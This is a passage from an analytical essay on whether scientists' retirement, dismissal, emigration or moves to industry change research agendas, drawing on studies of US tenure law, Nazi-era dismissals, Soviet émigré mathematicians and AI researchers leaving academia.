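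Congress ended mandatory retirement for tenured professors through the *Age Discrimination in Employment Amendments of 1986*. The act removed the upper age limit on protection from age discrimination for most workers from January 1987, but Section 6 let universities keep requiring tenured professors to retire at 70 until 31 December 1993. Congress granted the delay partly because some people feared that late retirements would block the hiring of new faculty, "traditionally a source of new ideas", as the National Academies put it. Steimer mistakenly attributes the change to a "1994 U.S. Supreme Court ruling", and Larrègue and Gingras repeat the mistake in their critique.

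The difference matters for the study because this law gave seven years' notice, while a court ruling can take everyone by surprise. A few states had also ended mandatory retirement earlier, and some universities had never had it, so 1994 is only an approximate starting date.

The law ending mandatory retirement kept more professors at work. *Mandatory Retirement and Age, Race, and Gender Diversity of University Faculties* (Ho, Mbonu and McDonough, 2021) tracks 14,908 professors at 166 American law schools. The share over 70 had stayed near 1% for two decades, then rose from 1.4% in 1993 to 14% in 2017. Of the professors who reached 70 after the law changed, 39% kept working.

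Estimates of how much this aged the scientific workforce vary widely:

- Fons-Rosen, Gaulé and Hrendash (2023), in *Why Has Science Become an Old Man's Game?*, modelled American chemistry departments, where the mean age of faculty rose from 39 in 1960 to 53 in 2010. Slower hiring explained half of the rise, and slower hiring and later retirement together explained close to 80%.
- *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering professors* attributes about half of the rise in the average age of faculty to late retirement, and estimates that universities would otherwise have hired about 20% more people.
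- Blau and Weinberg, whom the research blog Nintil quotes, put the share at only 8%, but for all working scientists, many of whom never had tenure.

The effect on ideas is much harder to find. Larrègue and Gingras read the published figure as showing a statistically significant gap between the ages of American and British references only in 1998 and 1999, when it is about 0.3 years. They extended the series and found no break after 1994. In the data that Cui and colleagues used, the two countries began to diverge around 1989, five years too early for the 1994 change to be the cause. In another database, the average reference age for 1995 to 2024 is 10 years for the United States and 9.9 for Britain. France, Germany and Switzerland still make professors retire, and none of them scores higher on disruption than the United States.

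A rough calculation also suggests that 0.3 years is too large. If science departments aged as fast as law schools, the share of their professors over 70 would have risen by about 3 percentage points between 1993 and 1999. Suppose each of these additional older professors held a post that would otherwise have gone to someone 40 career years younger. If the average age of a researcher's references rises by one month per career year, the older professor's references would be 3.3 years older than the replacement's, which would raise the department's average by 0.1 years. Doctoral students and postdocs also write many of the papers, so the direct effect should be even smaller. Older professors may also lead their colleagues to cite older work, but this indirect effect would have to be at least twice as large as the direct one within five years to produce a total of 0.3 years. The claim that the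 end of mandatory retirement caused a lasting turn towards older literature is not well supported.

Cui and colleagues also looked at scientists who changed universities, since a move brings them near colleagues they might not otherwise have worked with. In the 2022 version, scientists who moved went on to cite newer work than those who stayed, as did scientists who took up new topics or worked with younger co-authors. But people often move because they want to do something new, and Cui and colleagues write in that version that they cannot identify causes.

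### Whether older scientists accept new theories later

Planck's first claim is about belief, which citations measure poorly. Historians and sociologists have tested the claim more directly by working out when individual scientists accepted a particular theory.

Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978) studied how 67 British scientists responded to evolution in the decade after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Age explained less than 10% of the variation in whether and when they accepted that species evolve. Among the large majority who had accepted it by 1869, age was unrelated to how quickly they did so. The minority who still had not accepted it were almost ten years older on average than those who had. Some elderly scientists did resist the idea as Planck described, but they were too few to have determined whether it was generally accepted.

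Levin, Stephan and Walker returned to the same case in 1995. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, describes a study of the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869 in which age had no influence on acceptance. A sample this small could easily miss a modest effect.

Peter Messeri (1988) found that older geologists adopted plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust consists of moving plates, sooner than younger ones, which is the opposite of what Planck claimed. The explanation is that while most of a field regards a theory as heresy, supporting it can end a young scientist's career, but a professor with a secure post and an established reputation risks less by supporting it. Older scientists lose this advantage once the theory is respectable.

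All of these studies concern theories that were eventually accepted, usually on strong evidence, so they cannot show how older scientists treat a promising idea that never gets enough support to be tested. They also measure whether scientists accepted a theory, which is different from what Cui and colleagues measured. A botanist who accepted evolution at 60 but went on cataloguing ferns as before would count as open-minded in Hull's data, yet would have the same research agenda. Both sets of results can therefore be right, and what people work on affects the direction of a field more than what they believe.

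### Scientists who stay innovative

If ageing itself made scientists less innovative, the decline should be about the same for everyone. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, found that it is not. They used 49 million publications by 3 million scientists to separate generalists, who keep entering new fields, from specialists. A simple count of fields would favour people who publish a lot, so they fitted a curve to each career:

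F ∼ N^β

F is the number of different fields a scientist has worked in after N papers, and β measures how fast that number grows. Herbert Simon, who worked on economics, psychology and computer science, has a β of 0.72, while the particle physicist Giovanni Abbiendi has a β of 0.23. This means that each time their number of papers doubled, the number of fields they had worked in grew by about 65% for Simon and 17% for Abbiendi.

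Lin and colleagues then followed 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years. The chance of writing a paper among the most disruptive 5% fell with career age in every group, including the generalists. But the quarter of scientists with the highest β had the highest chance throughout, and late in their careers were about as disruptive as specialists were at the start of theirs. This quarter also published fewer papers a year and relied less on the literature they had read in training.

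This is a correlation, and people who like new problems may both change fields and write unusual papers. The result also does not independently support the *Science* study, because it relies on the same disputed index and two of its four authors, Lin and Wu, worked on both. Still, generalists and specialists of the same career age differ so much that the decline is hard to attribute to age alone.

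Gautheron (2023), in *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape*, used the words in abstracts, rather than citation indices, to measure how far the research topics of 2,094 high-energy physicists shifted between 2000–2009 and 2015–2019. Their field changed over this period. Experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, which began its high-energy research programme in 2010, found only what the standard theory had predicted, while dark matter and gravitational waves provided new topics to study.

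Physicists moved mostly to areas where they could reuse what they already knew. Those with larger networks of collaborators, which Gautheron calls "power", kept more stable research agendas. Those whose collaborators had more varied expertise changed their agendas more and branched out further. Staying at one institution made no clear difference once Gautheron adjusted for academic age. The sample excludes everyone who left high-energy physics, and they may have changed direction the most.

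### Age, seniority and commitment

A 60-year-old professor who resists a new method may do so because of age, because of the duties and power of a senior post, or because of 30 years spent working on the old method. These three factors rise together in most data. Retirement removes all three at once. Short of retirement, a change of job can remove the duties and power, but only a change of approach removes the commitment to the old method.

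Biological age is the weakest of the three explanations. The mental abilities researchers need decline significantly only at around 80, according to the literature reviewed in *The combined effects of age and seniority on research performance of full professors* (2018), and most researchers have retired by then. According to the Kellogg School of Management (2011), physicists now do their Nobel-winning work at an average age of 48 and almost never before 30.

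Seniority can make scientists either less or more open to new ideas. Administration and reviewing leave them less time to read, and scientists with large networks tend to have stable research agendas. But a secure position seems to have helped older geologists accept plate tectonics early. Senior scientists were also more likely to publish on new topics when they were supervising a younger scientist, according to an analysis of more than 20 million biomedical papers reported in Nature News' *Young scientists lead the way on fresh ideas* (2015).

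Commitment to past work fits more of the evidence than age or seniority does. In the 2022 data of Cui and colleagues, references aged faster for scientists whose greatest success came early, and who therefore had the most reason to stay with that work. Evans compares them to ageing musicians whose fans want to hear the old hits. The generalists in Lin and colleagues' data were as old as the specialists, and presumably about as senior, but were less committed to any one field. Beginners have no past work to be committed to, and Baten (2025) found, in 28 million articles, that teams with a larger share of beginners were more disruptive. But beginners are also usually young and junior, so that result alone cannot separate commitment from age and seniority.

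AI is a useful test of whether youth is enough to keep a field open to different approaches, because its researchers are young. In census data, their median age is 37 in industry and 42 in academia. At the rate that references get older as computer scientists age, this five-year gap would make academics' references about half a year older than industry researchers', far too little to explain a difference in what the two groups work on. Rapid hiring also keeps a field young whether or not its leaders retire, as it did in chemistry in the 1960s. If youth were enough, AI should be among the most varied sciences, but much AI research is on scaling.

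Position and commitment remain possible explanations, and neither depends on old age. The head of research at a frontier lab can be under 40 and decide which projects get chips. If the usual pattern holds, a 37-year-old who first published at 25 would most often cite a paper from around 2012, when deep learning was beginning to take over. Nobody has tested this for AI, but it would mean that a generation could share a commitment to one approach while still in mid-career. Replacing a research head with a colleague of the same generation would then leave that commitment unchanged.

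## Scientists who emigrated, were dismissed or changed university

Scientists who move, unlike those who die or retire, can continue the same research elsewhere, so moves can show whether a research agenda goes with the person or stays with the institution. Most moves are poor evidence because scientists choose when to leave and where to go. The best studies use political events that made many scientists move at once, for reasons unrelated to how their research was going.

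### Dismissals in Nazi Germany

In April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law that removed Jews and people it considered politically unreliable from the civil service, which employed most German professors. Waldinger (2010) reports in *Quality Matters* that mathematics departments lost 41 of their 224 professors by the end of 1934. Those 41, who included John von Neumann and Richard Courant, had produced 47% of the 224 professors' recent output, weighted by citations. Göttingen, one of the two leading departments, lost 10 of its 17 professors, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody.

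Because the losses were uneven, Waldinger could compare doctoral students in affected and unaffected departments before and after 1933. The data cover all 690 people who completed a mathematics doctorate at a German university between 1923 and 1938. Waldinger rated each department by the citations to its professors' earlier work, so the rating changed only when someone arrived or left. The last column shows the estimated effect of raising that rating by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much departments differ.

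| Outcome for doctoral students | Average | Effect of a better faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any citations over a lifetime | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

Students depended heavily on their professors, who could hardly keep advising them from abroad. Universities also took years to replace the dismissed professors. The government had formally retired them, and a university could fill a vacant chair only if its previous holder gave up their pension rights. Students of highly cited professors suffered most, according to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010).

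In *Peer effects in science* (2012), Waldinger found no evidence that professors of physics, chemistry and mathematics who kept their posts became less productive when they lost colleagues in their own department, even very eminent ones. Losing a co-author did make them less productive. In Waldinger's 2009 draft of the paper, the loss of an average co-author reduced a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. The effect appeared only when the two had written together in the four years before the dismissal. In another version of the paper, Waldinger says the results differ for students because young researchers do not yet have a professional network outside their university.

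The finding that local colleagues do not matter may not hold everywhere. In *Peer Effects in Academic Research*, Bosquet, Combes and colleagues used a French national contest that determined where researchers worked. Once they grouped colleagues precisely by specialism, gender and age, they found that researchers benefited from their colleagues, including ones they never wrote with. Waldinger's draft also grouped colleagues by specialism but found no effect, so how broadly each study defined a colleague does not fully explain the disagreement.

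Even if the remaining professors worked as well as before, their departments declined. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger later compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. According to a summary of his work in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013), departments that had lost professors produced less research for a long time, mainly because they hired weaker researchers afterwards.

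These German studies all measured how much scientists produced, not what they worked on. They suggest that losing a department's leaders can have no immediate effect on the remaining professors but still deprive the department of the students and recruits who would have continued its research agenda. The effect on science as a whole was probably smaller. Waldinger's draft cites quantitative work that found the dismissals contributed only mildly to the shift of scientific leadership from Germany to the United States.

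### Émigré chemists in the United States

Moser and colleagues studied how some of the dismissed scientists affected research in their new country. Of 535 chemists who taught at German and Austrian universities, 93 lost their posts, and 26 of these later worked in the United States. If the émigrés brought their research agendas with them, Americans should have begun to work more in the émigrés' fields.

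Moser and colleagues used patents, which are a good record of invention in chemistry, and treated each of 166 American patent classes as a field. The émigrés had patents in 60 of them. The other 106 served as the comparison group because they contained patents by German chemists who had not moved to the United States. The researchers then counted patents by American inventors, excluding the émigrés' own.

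| | Patents per field and year, 1920–1932 | Patents per field and year, 1933–1970 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Émigrés' fields | 149 | 287 | +138 |
| Other German chemists' fields | 218 | 249 | +30 |

The unadjusted difference is about 108 extra patents per field per year. Adjusting for each field's age, foreign patenting and patent-sharing agreements between companies lowers the estimate to 75 extra patents, a 31% increase.

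This figure would be too high if the émigrés had chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore predicted where the émigrés would work from the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they could not have known they would have to leave. With this method, the estimated increase rose to 71%. One possible reason is that anti-Semitism kept émigrés out of the most promising fields. The chemical company Du Pont, for instance, rejected the biochemist Carl Neuberg for looking too Jewish.

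The size of the effect is uncertain. When Moser and colleagues allowed each field to have its own trend, many of the yearly estimates were no longer statistically significant. Only 13 of the 26 émigrés held American patents, and it seems unlikely that 13 people raised invention by a third across 60 fields on their own. Moser and colleagues suggest that a wider group of refugees, including younger chemists who had not yet become professors, tended to work in the same fields as the professors.

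The growth in patenting came from inventors who were new to the émigrés' fields. About 58 more inventors a year entered each of these fields than would otherwise have done so, an increase of 35%, and three-quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 fields. Inventors who were already active before 1933 did not patent more if they worked in the émigrés' fields, and by most estimates they became slightly less likely to patent.

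Some of these people learned directly from the émigrés. The 47 inventors who shared a patent with an émigré had only 8 patents between them before 1933, half of them purely in what became the émigrés' fields. Afterwards they had 568, of which 83% were purely in those fields. These figures overstate the change, because 134 of the patents were joint patents with an émigré and so belonged to an émigré's field by definition. But among people who had patented with these co-inventors, the share of patents purely in the émigrés' fields also rose, from 37% to 72%.

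The gap between the émigrés' fields and the other fields was close to zero before 1933 and did not peak until the 1950s and early 1960s.

### Soviet mathematicians after 1992

In mathematics, the arrival of eminent foreigners had a much less welcome effect on the people already there. For most of the period from 1922 to 1992, the Soviet government restricted its scientists' contact with the West, and Soviet and Western mathematicians came to specialise in different fields. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. When the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States.

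Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, compared American mathematicians who had worked on Soviet specialities with those who had not. The Soviet mathematicians who emigrated to the United States were few but very productive. They soon wrote about 12% of the American papers in the fields where Soviet work had been most concentrated, and less than 4% in the fields where American work had been most concentrated.

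To measure each American's exposure, Borjas and Doran calculated the correlation between two lists: the share of the person's papers before 1990 in each of 63 fields, and the share of all Soviet papers in each field. A value of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. They then estimated this equation:

papers = person + year + experience + θ × (after 1992) × (overlap)

The first three terms account for lasting differences between people, general trends and the usual course of a career. "After 1992" is 1 from 1992 and 0 before. θ is the change in yearly papers for someone whose work matched Soviet research perfectly, relative to the change for someone whose work was unrelated to it.

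An American whose specialities perfectly matched those of the émigrés lost an estimated 0.133 papers a year, or about 2.2 papers over 17 years. Borjas and Doran present this as the loss of the average American, who published 6.8 papers in that time, but few Americans came close to a perfect match of 1. The highest overlap among the ten most prolific Americans was 0.63, and the average among doctoral advisers was 0.09. An adviser with average overlap would have lost about 0.2 papers, or 3% of the average output. The losses were concentrated among people who specialised in the same things as the émigrés.

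Borjas and Doran also grouped the Americans by a different index of how similar their work was to Soviet research, and used each group's earlier record to predict how many papers it would publish from 1992 to 1999.

| Group | Predicted papers a year | Actual papers a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar quarter of Americans | 5,062 | 4,015 | −1,047 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 | +87 |
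| Least similar quarter | 901 | 1,253 | +353 |
| All Americans | 9,482 | 8,875 | −607 |
| Americans and Soviet émigrés together | 9,482 | 9,246 | −236 |

The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the ones the Americans did not write, and the remaining difference of 236 is not statistically significant. In a second calculation that runs to 2008, the Americans' own shortfall is 149 papers a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The evidence that total American output fell is therefore much stronger for the 1990s than for the whole period.

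Among the quarter of American mathematicians whose fields overlapped most with Soviet research, the number of papers in the most-cited tenth also fell, by about 18%. Those who wrote with an émigré seem to have avoided this decline, but they did not publish more top papers either. Younger mathematicians were affected most. Those with less than ten years' experience and a high overlap with Soviet research became much more likely to stop publishing, and many others moved to less productive universities.

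In later work, which Moser and colleagues cite, Borjas and Doran found that some American mathematicians switched away from the Soviet émigrés' fields to avoid competing with them. In chemistry, the arrival of eminent émigrés had instead drawn Americans into the émigrés' fields.

### Why chemistry grew and mathematics did not

Part of the explanation is that academic mathematics did not grow enough to absorb the new arrivals. The number of full-time faculty with doctorates at departments that trained doctoral students hardly changed between 1990 and 1994, rising from 6,008 to 6,147, and it fell at the strongest 82 departments. The chair of Harvard's mathematics department and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in, and all of them refused. Each post that went to an émigré would probably otherwise have gone to an American. Space in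 good journals and leading mathematicians' time to read new work were also limited.

The chemists' fields could grow more easily than mathematics because one inventor's patent does not take a place from another inventor. Companies could also hire more chemists if the work looked profitable, whereas a mathematics department could expand only if its university created a new post.

The two studies also counted different people. Borjas and Doran followed Americans who had published before 1990, while Moser and colleagues included everyone who entered a field later. Established researchers gained nothing on average in either study. If Moser and colleagues had counted only inventors who were active before 1933, they would have found no growth. Mathematicians who started after 1990 might likewise have taken up Soviet ideas, but the main results would not include them.

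Students with a Soviet adviser later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than others, but they were only about 3% of students. Those whose American advisers had worked on Soviet specialities did worse than before. Borjas and Doran's rough calculation gives a small net loss for students as a whole.

### What a scientist takes along

Published work remains available after its author leaves, but people may not use it. English translations of Soviet journals had been available since 1949, but Americans often overlooked them. In 1962 the American space agency announced that a satellite had detected a radiation belt with an unexpected boundary. Soviet rockets had detected the same belt in 1959, and translated journals had already reported it.

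American researchers paid more attention to Soviet research once they could meet the people who did it. After 1990, the share of their citations that went to Soviet papers written before the collapse rose to about 40% above its earlier trend. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Nicolai Reshetikhin, a visiting Soviet mathematician, could help because Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

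Ordinary job changes show a similar pattern. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat studied eminent American life scientists who moved to another institution, and tracked citations to work they had published before the move. Scientists at the old location kept citing this work about as much, and scientists at the new location cited it more, but patents from the old location cited it less. Academics seem able to keep using a departed colleague's papers, while inventors in industry may depend more on talking to the author.

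Training and advice tend to move with the scientist. The German students lost them when their professors left, and the émigré chemists' American co-inventors gained them. They can also sustain a research agenda in one place for decades. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school of mathematics at Moscow State University that attracted some of the country's best young people, including Vladimir Arnold, who founded a new branch of geometry. Borjas and Doran argue that Americans did far less work in these areas because they had nobody like Kolmogorov and Arnold. Their argument is a historical judgement, not a measured effect, but it helps explain how two large communities could work on such different things for so long.

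### What moves between AI companies lack

A researcher who moves from one frontier lab to another also takes unwritten knowledge, such as which experiments failed and how to rescue a large training run. The old employer keeps the code, models and internal reports, so it probably loses less than a university does. It also does not have to wait years for a successor, as German universities did. Junior staff who relied on the researcher and stay behind are most at risk.

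It is unclear whether a newcomer's field in AI would grow, as in chemistry, or crowd others out, as in mathematics. AI companies have been able to create posts quickly, but computing power is scarce. If a company gives a new arrival a large share of its chips, another team gets fewer.

A researcher who joins from a rival AI company probably also brings less new knowledge than the Soviet mathematicians did, who had worked apart from Americans for decades, on different problems and with different teachers. Such a move may spread a technical secret without changing anyone's research agenda.

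The greatest difficulty is that these moves have no outside cause. The German chemists left because of a racial law, and their patents show what they worked on before they knew of it. Langford left Microsoft after its agenda had changed, and a researcher may also choose a new employer because it has already decided to pursue certain work. If the new employer then does more of that work, the hire could be a result of the change in direction and not its cause. Recording what people worked on before they moved would help, but it would not explain why they moved when they did. A closer equivalent to the German or Soviet case would be a sudden change in visa rules that forced some researchers out of a country and left similar colleagues in place.

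## AI professors who moved to companies

Moves from universities to companies are the best measured kind of exit in AI. These researchers chose to leave, unlike the chemists whom the Nazi government dismissed, but thousands have left, and payroll and patent records show what many of them did next.

Earlier studies relied mainly on publications, so they lost track of anyone who joined a company and stopped publishing. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publications to US census records of jobs and earnings to follow 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. The share who worked in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019, but "industry" here means any employer outside higher education, including hospitals and banks as well as frontier labs. Companies' share of AI papers rose much less, from 27% to 32%.

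### Who leaves

In 2021, 6.6% of academic AI researchers under 40 moved to industry, compared with 1.1% of older ones. Highly cited researchers are also more likely to leave. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a model in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to leave in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This figure compares two extremes, so it is of little use for estimating how likely a typical researcher is to leave.

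Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared researchers whose first submission to the ICLR conference was accepted with researchers whose similar papers were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years, and the effect was largest among students and postdocs.

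Dominant researchers are probably a small minority of those who leave. A postdoc who joins Amazon will do their future work there, but few postdocs have set the research agenda for others.

### What changes after the move

People who change jobs may differ from people who stay. They may be more ambitious, for example, or less settled. Akcigit and colleagues therefore compared researchers who left for industry with researchers who moved from one university to another, matching them by field, age and year. They counted a move as permanent if the researcher had spent the previous four years in academia and then spent four in industry. They left out the year before each move, when people may already be neglecting their old job to look for a new one.

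The last row of the table is a rough calculation that assumes the leavers' output would otherwise have stayed the same.

| | Papers per year | Patents per year |
|---|---|---|
| Leavers before the move | 2.09 | 0.06 |
| Estimated change three years after the move | −65% | +530% |
| Implied rate after the move | 0.74 | 0.38 |

The rise in patents looks enormous because the earlier rate was almost zero. The increase is about one patent every two or three years, and the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of about 2 to 18 times the earlier rate.

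Earnings of AI researchers who moved to companies rose by 63% relative to those of researchers who moved to another university. Before the move, those who joined companies had earned about 37% less on average than those who changed university, so the increase roughly closed the gap. Only a few people earn the famous salaries. The top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $1.94 million in 2021, compared with $392,000 for the top 1% in academia, both in 2015 dollars.

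The comparison controls for whatever all job-changers have in common, but not for the reasons one person chose a company and another chose a university. Someone who had lost interest in writing papers, or whose work had just become patentable, might well choose a company, and their output would have changed somewhat anyway. The two groups also differed from the start, since those who moved between universities had published 3.39 papers a year. Their output followed similar trends before the moves, which is reassuring, but the check covers only a few years. A fall in papers also does not necessarily mean a fall in research, because companies keep much of their work private.

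Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar decline with different data. Five years after joining one of the six companies, researchers published 57% fewer papers relative to people who had started tenure-track university jobs. The decline was 46% for AI papers and 65% for papers in other areas of computer science, so AI made up a larger share of what they still published. Within AI, the decline was smallest in language processing, where companies' computing power and data give them the greatest advantage.

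From these figures, Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computer science papers a year. They treat this estimate cautiously, partly because the people who moved to companies had already been increasing their output faster than the others. The calculation also leaves out anyone who publishes more because a departure has opened up a university post or a research problem, as outsiders did after biomedical researchers died.

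### What students lost

Professors who leave also stop teaching. Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, studied how this affected the AI start-ups that students later founded. In the fuller 2022 version, they identified 211 AI professors at North American universities who left fully or partly between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 joined companies and 62 founded their own, while 70 of the 211 kept a university post. Departures rose from one in 2004 to 40 a year in 2017 and 2018. The true number is probably higher, because the search relied on LinkedIn profiles and found only 71% of AI professors, on average, at the four universities where they checked it.

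"Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship" compared the share of AI professors who left each university each year with the number of later graduates who founded AI companies. When the departure rate of tenured professors was one standard deviation higher, about 5% fewer graduates founded AI companies, and their start-ups each raised 20% less early funding, a difference of about $1.66 million.

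For the number of founders, one standard deviation is roughly the loss of one professor from an average group of seven over six years. Given the form of the study's equation, a 5% fall means about 0.08 fewer founders per graduating year at an average university, or one fewer every twelve years. The funding result is harder to take literally, because it implies that losing one of seven tenured professors within three years would cut the funding of later start-ups by about 60%, and only 276 AI start-ups had usable data.

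Departures mattered most when the professor was tenured, worked at a university with a top-ten computer science department, or specialized in deep learning. The effect was clearest among master's and doctoral students. Departures of untenured professors had no clear effect, perhaps because some left after failing to get tenure and few had supervised doctoral students.

The effect on the number of founders came mainly from departures four to six years before graduation, usually before the student had enrolled. Departures one to three years before graduation made no clear difference. Gofman and Jin attribute this to the fact that students who overlapped with a professor had already learned from them, while later students never had the chance. Graduates who founded companies did so an average of 2.4 years after finishing. A professor's departure in 2010 could therefore keep someone who enrolled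 in 2011 and graduated in 2015 from starting a company in 2017.

They also tested several other explanations:

- Students might have followed their professors into companies. Recent students should then have been affected most, but they were affected least.
- Strong students might have enrolled elsewhere. The number of new doctoral students with prestigious fellowships did not fall after departures.
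- The local economy might have weakened. Start-ups in other areas of information technology showed no decline, and 87% of the AI founders had set up their companies in a different city from their university.

These checks make the loss of the professors' teaching the most plausible explanation, though the professors chose when to leave. The finding resembles Waldinger's result for German mathematics students, who also did worse after their professors left.

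Start-ups are a narrow measure of what students do, because a graduate who joined Google's AI research group counts the same as one who gave up AI. Still, the result for deep-learning professors shows how a department can lose expertise in an area as the field turns to it. Students at the affected universities seem to have had less access to expert training in deep learning while it was becoming the dominant approach in AI.

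### Whether the work becomes less original

*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) examined how researchers' work changed after they moved to industry. Its data cover 1.7 million papers and 143,000 researchers from 2000 to 2021, according to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an inventory of 105 studies. After the move, researchers' papers tended to be less novel, less disruptive and less cited, and the decline grew with time in industry. Disruption also falls over academics' careers, so only a steeper fall among those who moved would count as an effect of industry.

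Other studies seem to contradict this. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared AI papers by company teams and university teams. Among papers from 2015, those by company teams were 74% more likely to be in the most cited tenth. Company papers also scored 42% higher on the disruption index, though that percentage is hard to interpret because the index can be zero or negative. University papers were more novel, with a median score for unusual combinations of sources that was 2.8 times that of company papers in 2020.

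In *I, Google*, Yue (2023) tried to separate the effect of companies from the quality of the people they hire. At leading AI conferences, papers with a company author received an average of 115 citations, compared with 38 for other papers. Yue then studied 3,965 researchers who held university and company posts at the same time, and compared the papers each person wrote with their company team to those they wrote with their university team. The company papers received only 12% to 44% more citations, so most of the original gap came from companies hiring people whose work was already widely cited.

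| Study | What it compares | Result for company work |
|---|---|---|
| Jurowetzki and colleagues | Researchers before and after joining industry | Less cited, less disruptive, less novel |
| Liang and colleagues | Company teams and university teams | More cited, more disruptive, less novel |
| Yue | Company and university papers by the same people | More cited |
| Miserocchi and colleagues | New staff at top companies and new tenure-track staff | More AI papers in the most cited tenth, but a lower chance of producing any cited work |

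The results on novelty are consistent with this. Novelty depends on a paper's own references, while citations and disruption depend on what later authors cite. If a company releases a language model that thousands of people use, later authors will cite the paper that describes it and may not cite the older work behind it. The paper will then score well on citations and disruption even if it combines only familiar sources. Liang and colleagues also found that company teams are especially likely to cite other company teams, which could raise company papers' scores further.

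The two studies may disagree about disruption because they use different comparisons. Suppose academics' papers have an average disruption score of 0.05 and a company hires someone whose papers average 0.10. If that person's average drops to 0.07 after the move, their work has become less disruptive, but the papers they write at the company are still more disruptive than the average university paper. Both studies would then be right, although nobody has tested this explanation directly.

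Citation results also depend on whether a study counts citations per paper or per researcher. A researcher who goes from four papers a year with 20 citations each to one with 50 has more citations per paper but fewer in total. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), an earlier study of 60,701 researchers by Jurowetzki, Hain and two colleagues, found that those in industry published the fewest papers per year but received about twice as many citations per paper as academics.

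Unlike people who move to a company full-time, the researchers in Yue's study could take projects that needed more data or chips to the company and keep the rest at the university. This may be why their company papers did well while the researchers in the 2025 study lost citations.

The evidence that moving to a company makes a researcher's published work less novel is fairly consistent, but it does not show that AI research as a whole became less original. One study in Wu and colleagues' inventory found that AI research became more disruptive after 2014, when departures from universities were increasing.

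### Geoffrey Hinton's move to Google

Averages can also hide cases in which a departure strengthened a research agenda. In 2013 Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto professor and a pioneer of neural networks, sold Google a start-up from his laboratory and joined Google with two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. The year before, the three had won a major image-recognition contest by a large margin with a neural network.

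At Google, Hinton continued the same line of research with more resources. Yue's example is a 2015 paper on distillation, a way to make a model smaller and cheaper to run while keeping most of its performance. Researchers at Cornell had developed the idea nearly a decade earlier. Hinton's team extended it to neural networks and used Google's private speech and image data to show that it worked at scale. The work followed directly from Hinton's academic research and suited Google, which wanted models that could run on phones. A conference rejected the paper, but it had more than 14,000 citations by May 2023.

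When Hinton moved to a company, two of his closest collaborators could go with him, unlike the collaborators of a biomedical star who died. Their shared research agenda gained data and computing power. Toronto lost a full-time professor, but the approach he had championed there kept growing.

It is less clear how much of that growth came from Hinton's move. Google had set up its own deep-learning group, Google Brain, in 2011 and had trained large neural networks on about 16,000 processors before he arrived. The success in the image contest also came before he left Toronto. Google probably hired him because it already believed in deep learning, and other companies were investing in it too. His arrival may have sped up work that was already under way.

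### The missing test

None of these studies measures whether the department or subfield that a professor left changed its topics. They measure how much the people who moved published and patented, the companies their students founded, and how original or widely cited their papers were. When they examine topics, they track the people who moved to or worked with companies. Yue, for example, found that researchers with both university and company posts worked more on language processing and engineering in their company papers, and less on problems from medicine, biochemistry and physics.

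The closest evidence on those who remain at universities is about whole fields. IIM Bangalore's *The field factor* summarises research suggesting that in fields where companies publish a lot, academics may pay less attention to topics far from industry's interests. That could happen even if no professors left, for instance because companies fund university research.

Researchers could test the effect of these departures directly by applying Azoulay and colleagues' method to Gofman and Jin's 211 professors. They would match each professor's subfield with that of a similar professor who stayed, then compare the topics everyone else worked on over the next five to ten years, both in the professor's old department and in the rest of the subfield.

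If the professor had kept other researchers on a particular approach, their work should move away from it faster than work in the matched subfield. If funding and good results had kept them on it, the two subfields should develop similarly. Any effect should also be weaker for the 70 professors who kept a university post. With only 211 departures, many from the same few universities, the test would probably detect only large changes.

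A bigger problem is that companies tend to hire from subfields they expect to grow, so the two groups might diverge even if the departures had no effect. The test would need a natural experiment. ICLR's decisions on borderline papers are close to one, but acceptance also draws attention to a paper's topic and mainly affects the careers of students and postdocs. A sudden hiring freeze would be better, because it would stop some professors from joining the same companies that had hired their colleagues just before.

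## Three past changes of direction in AI

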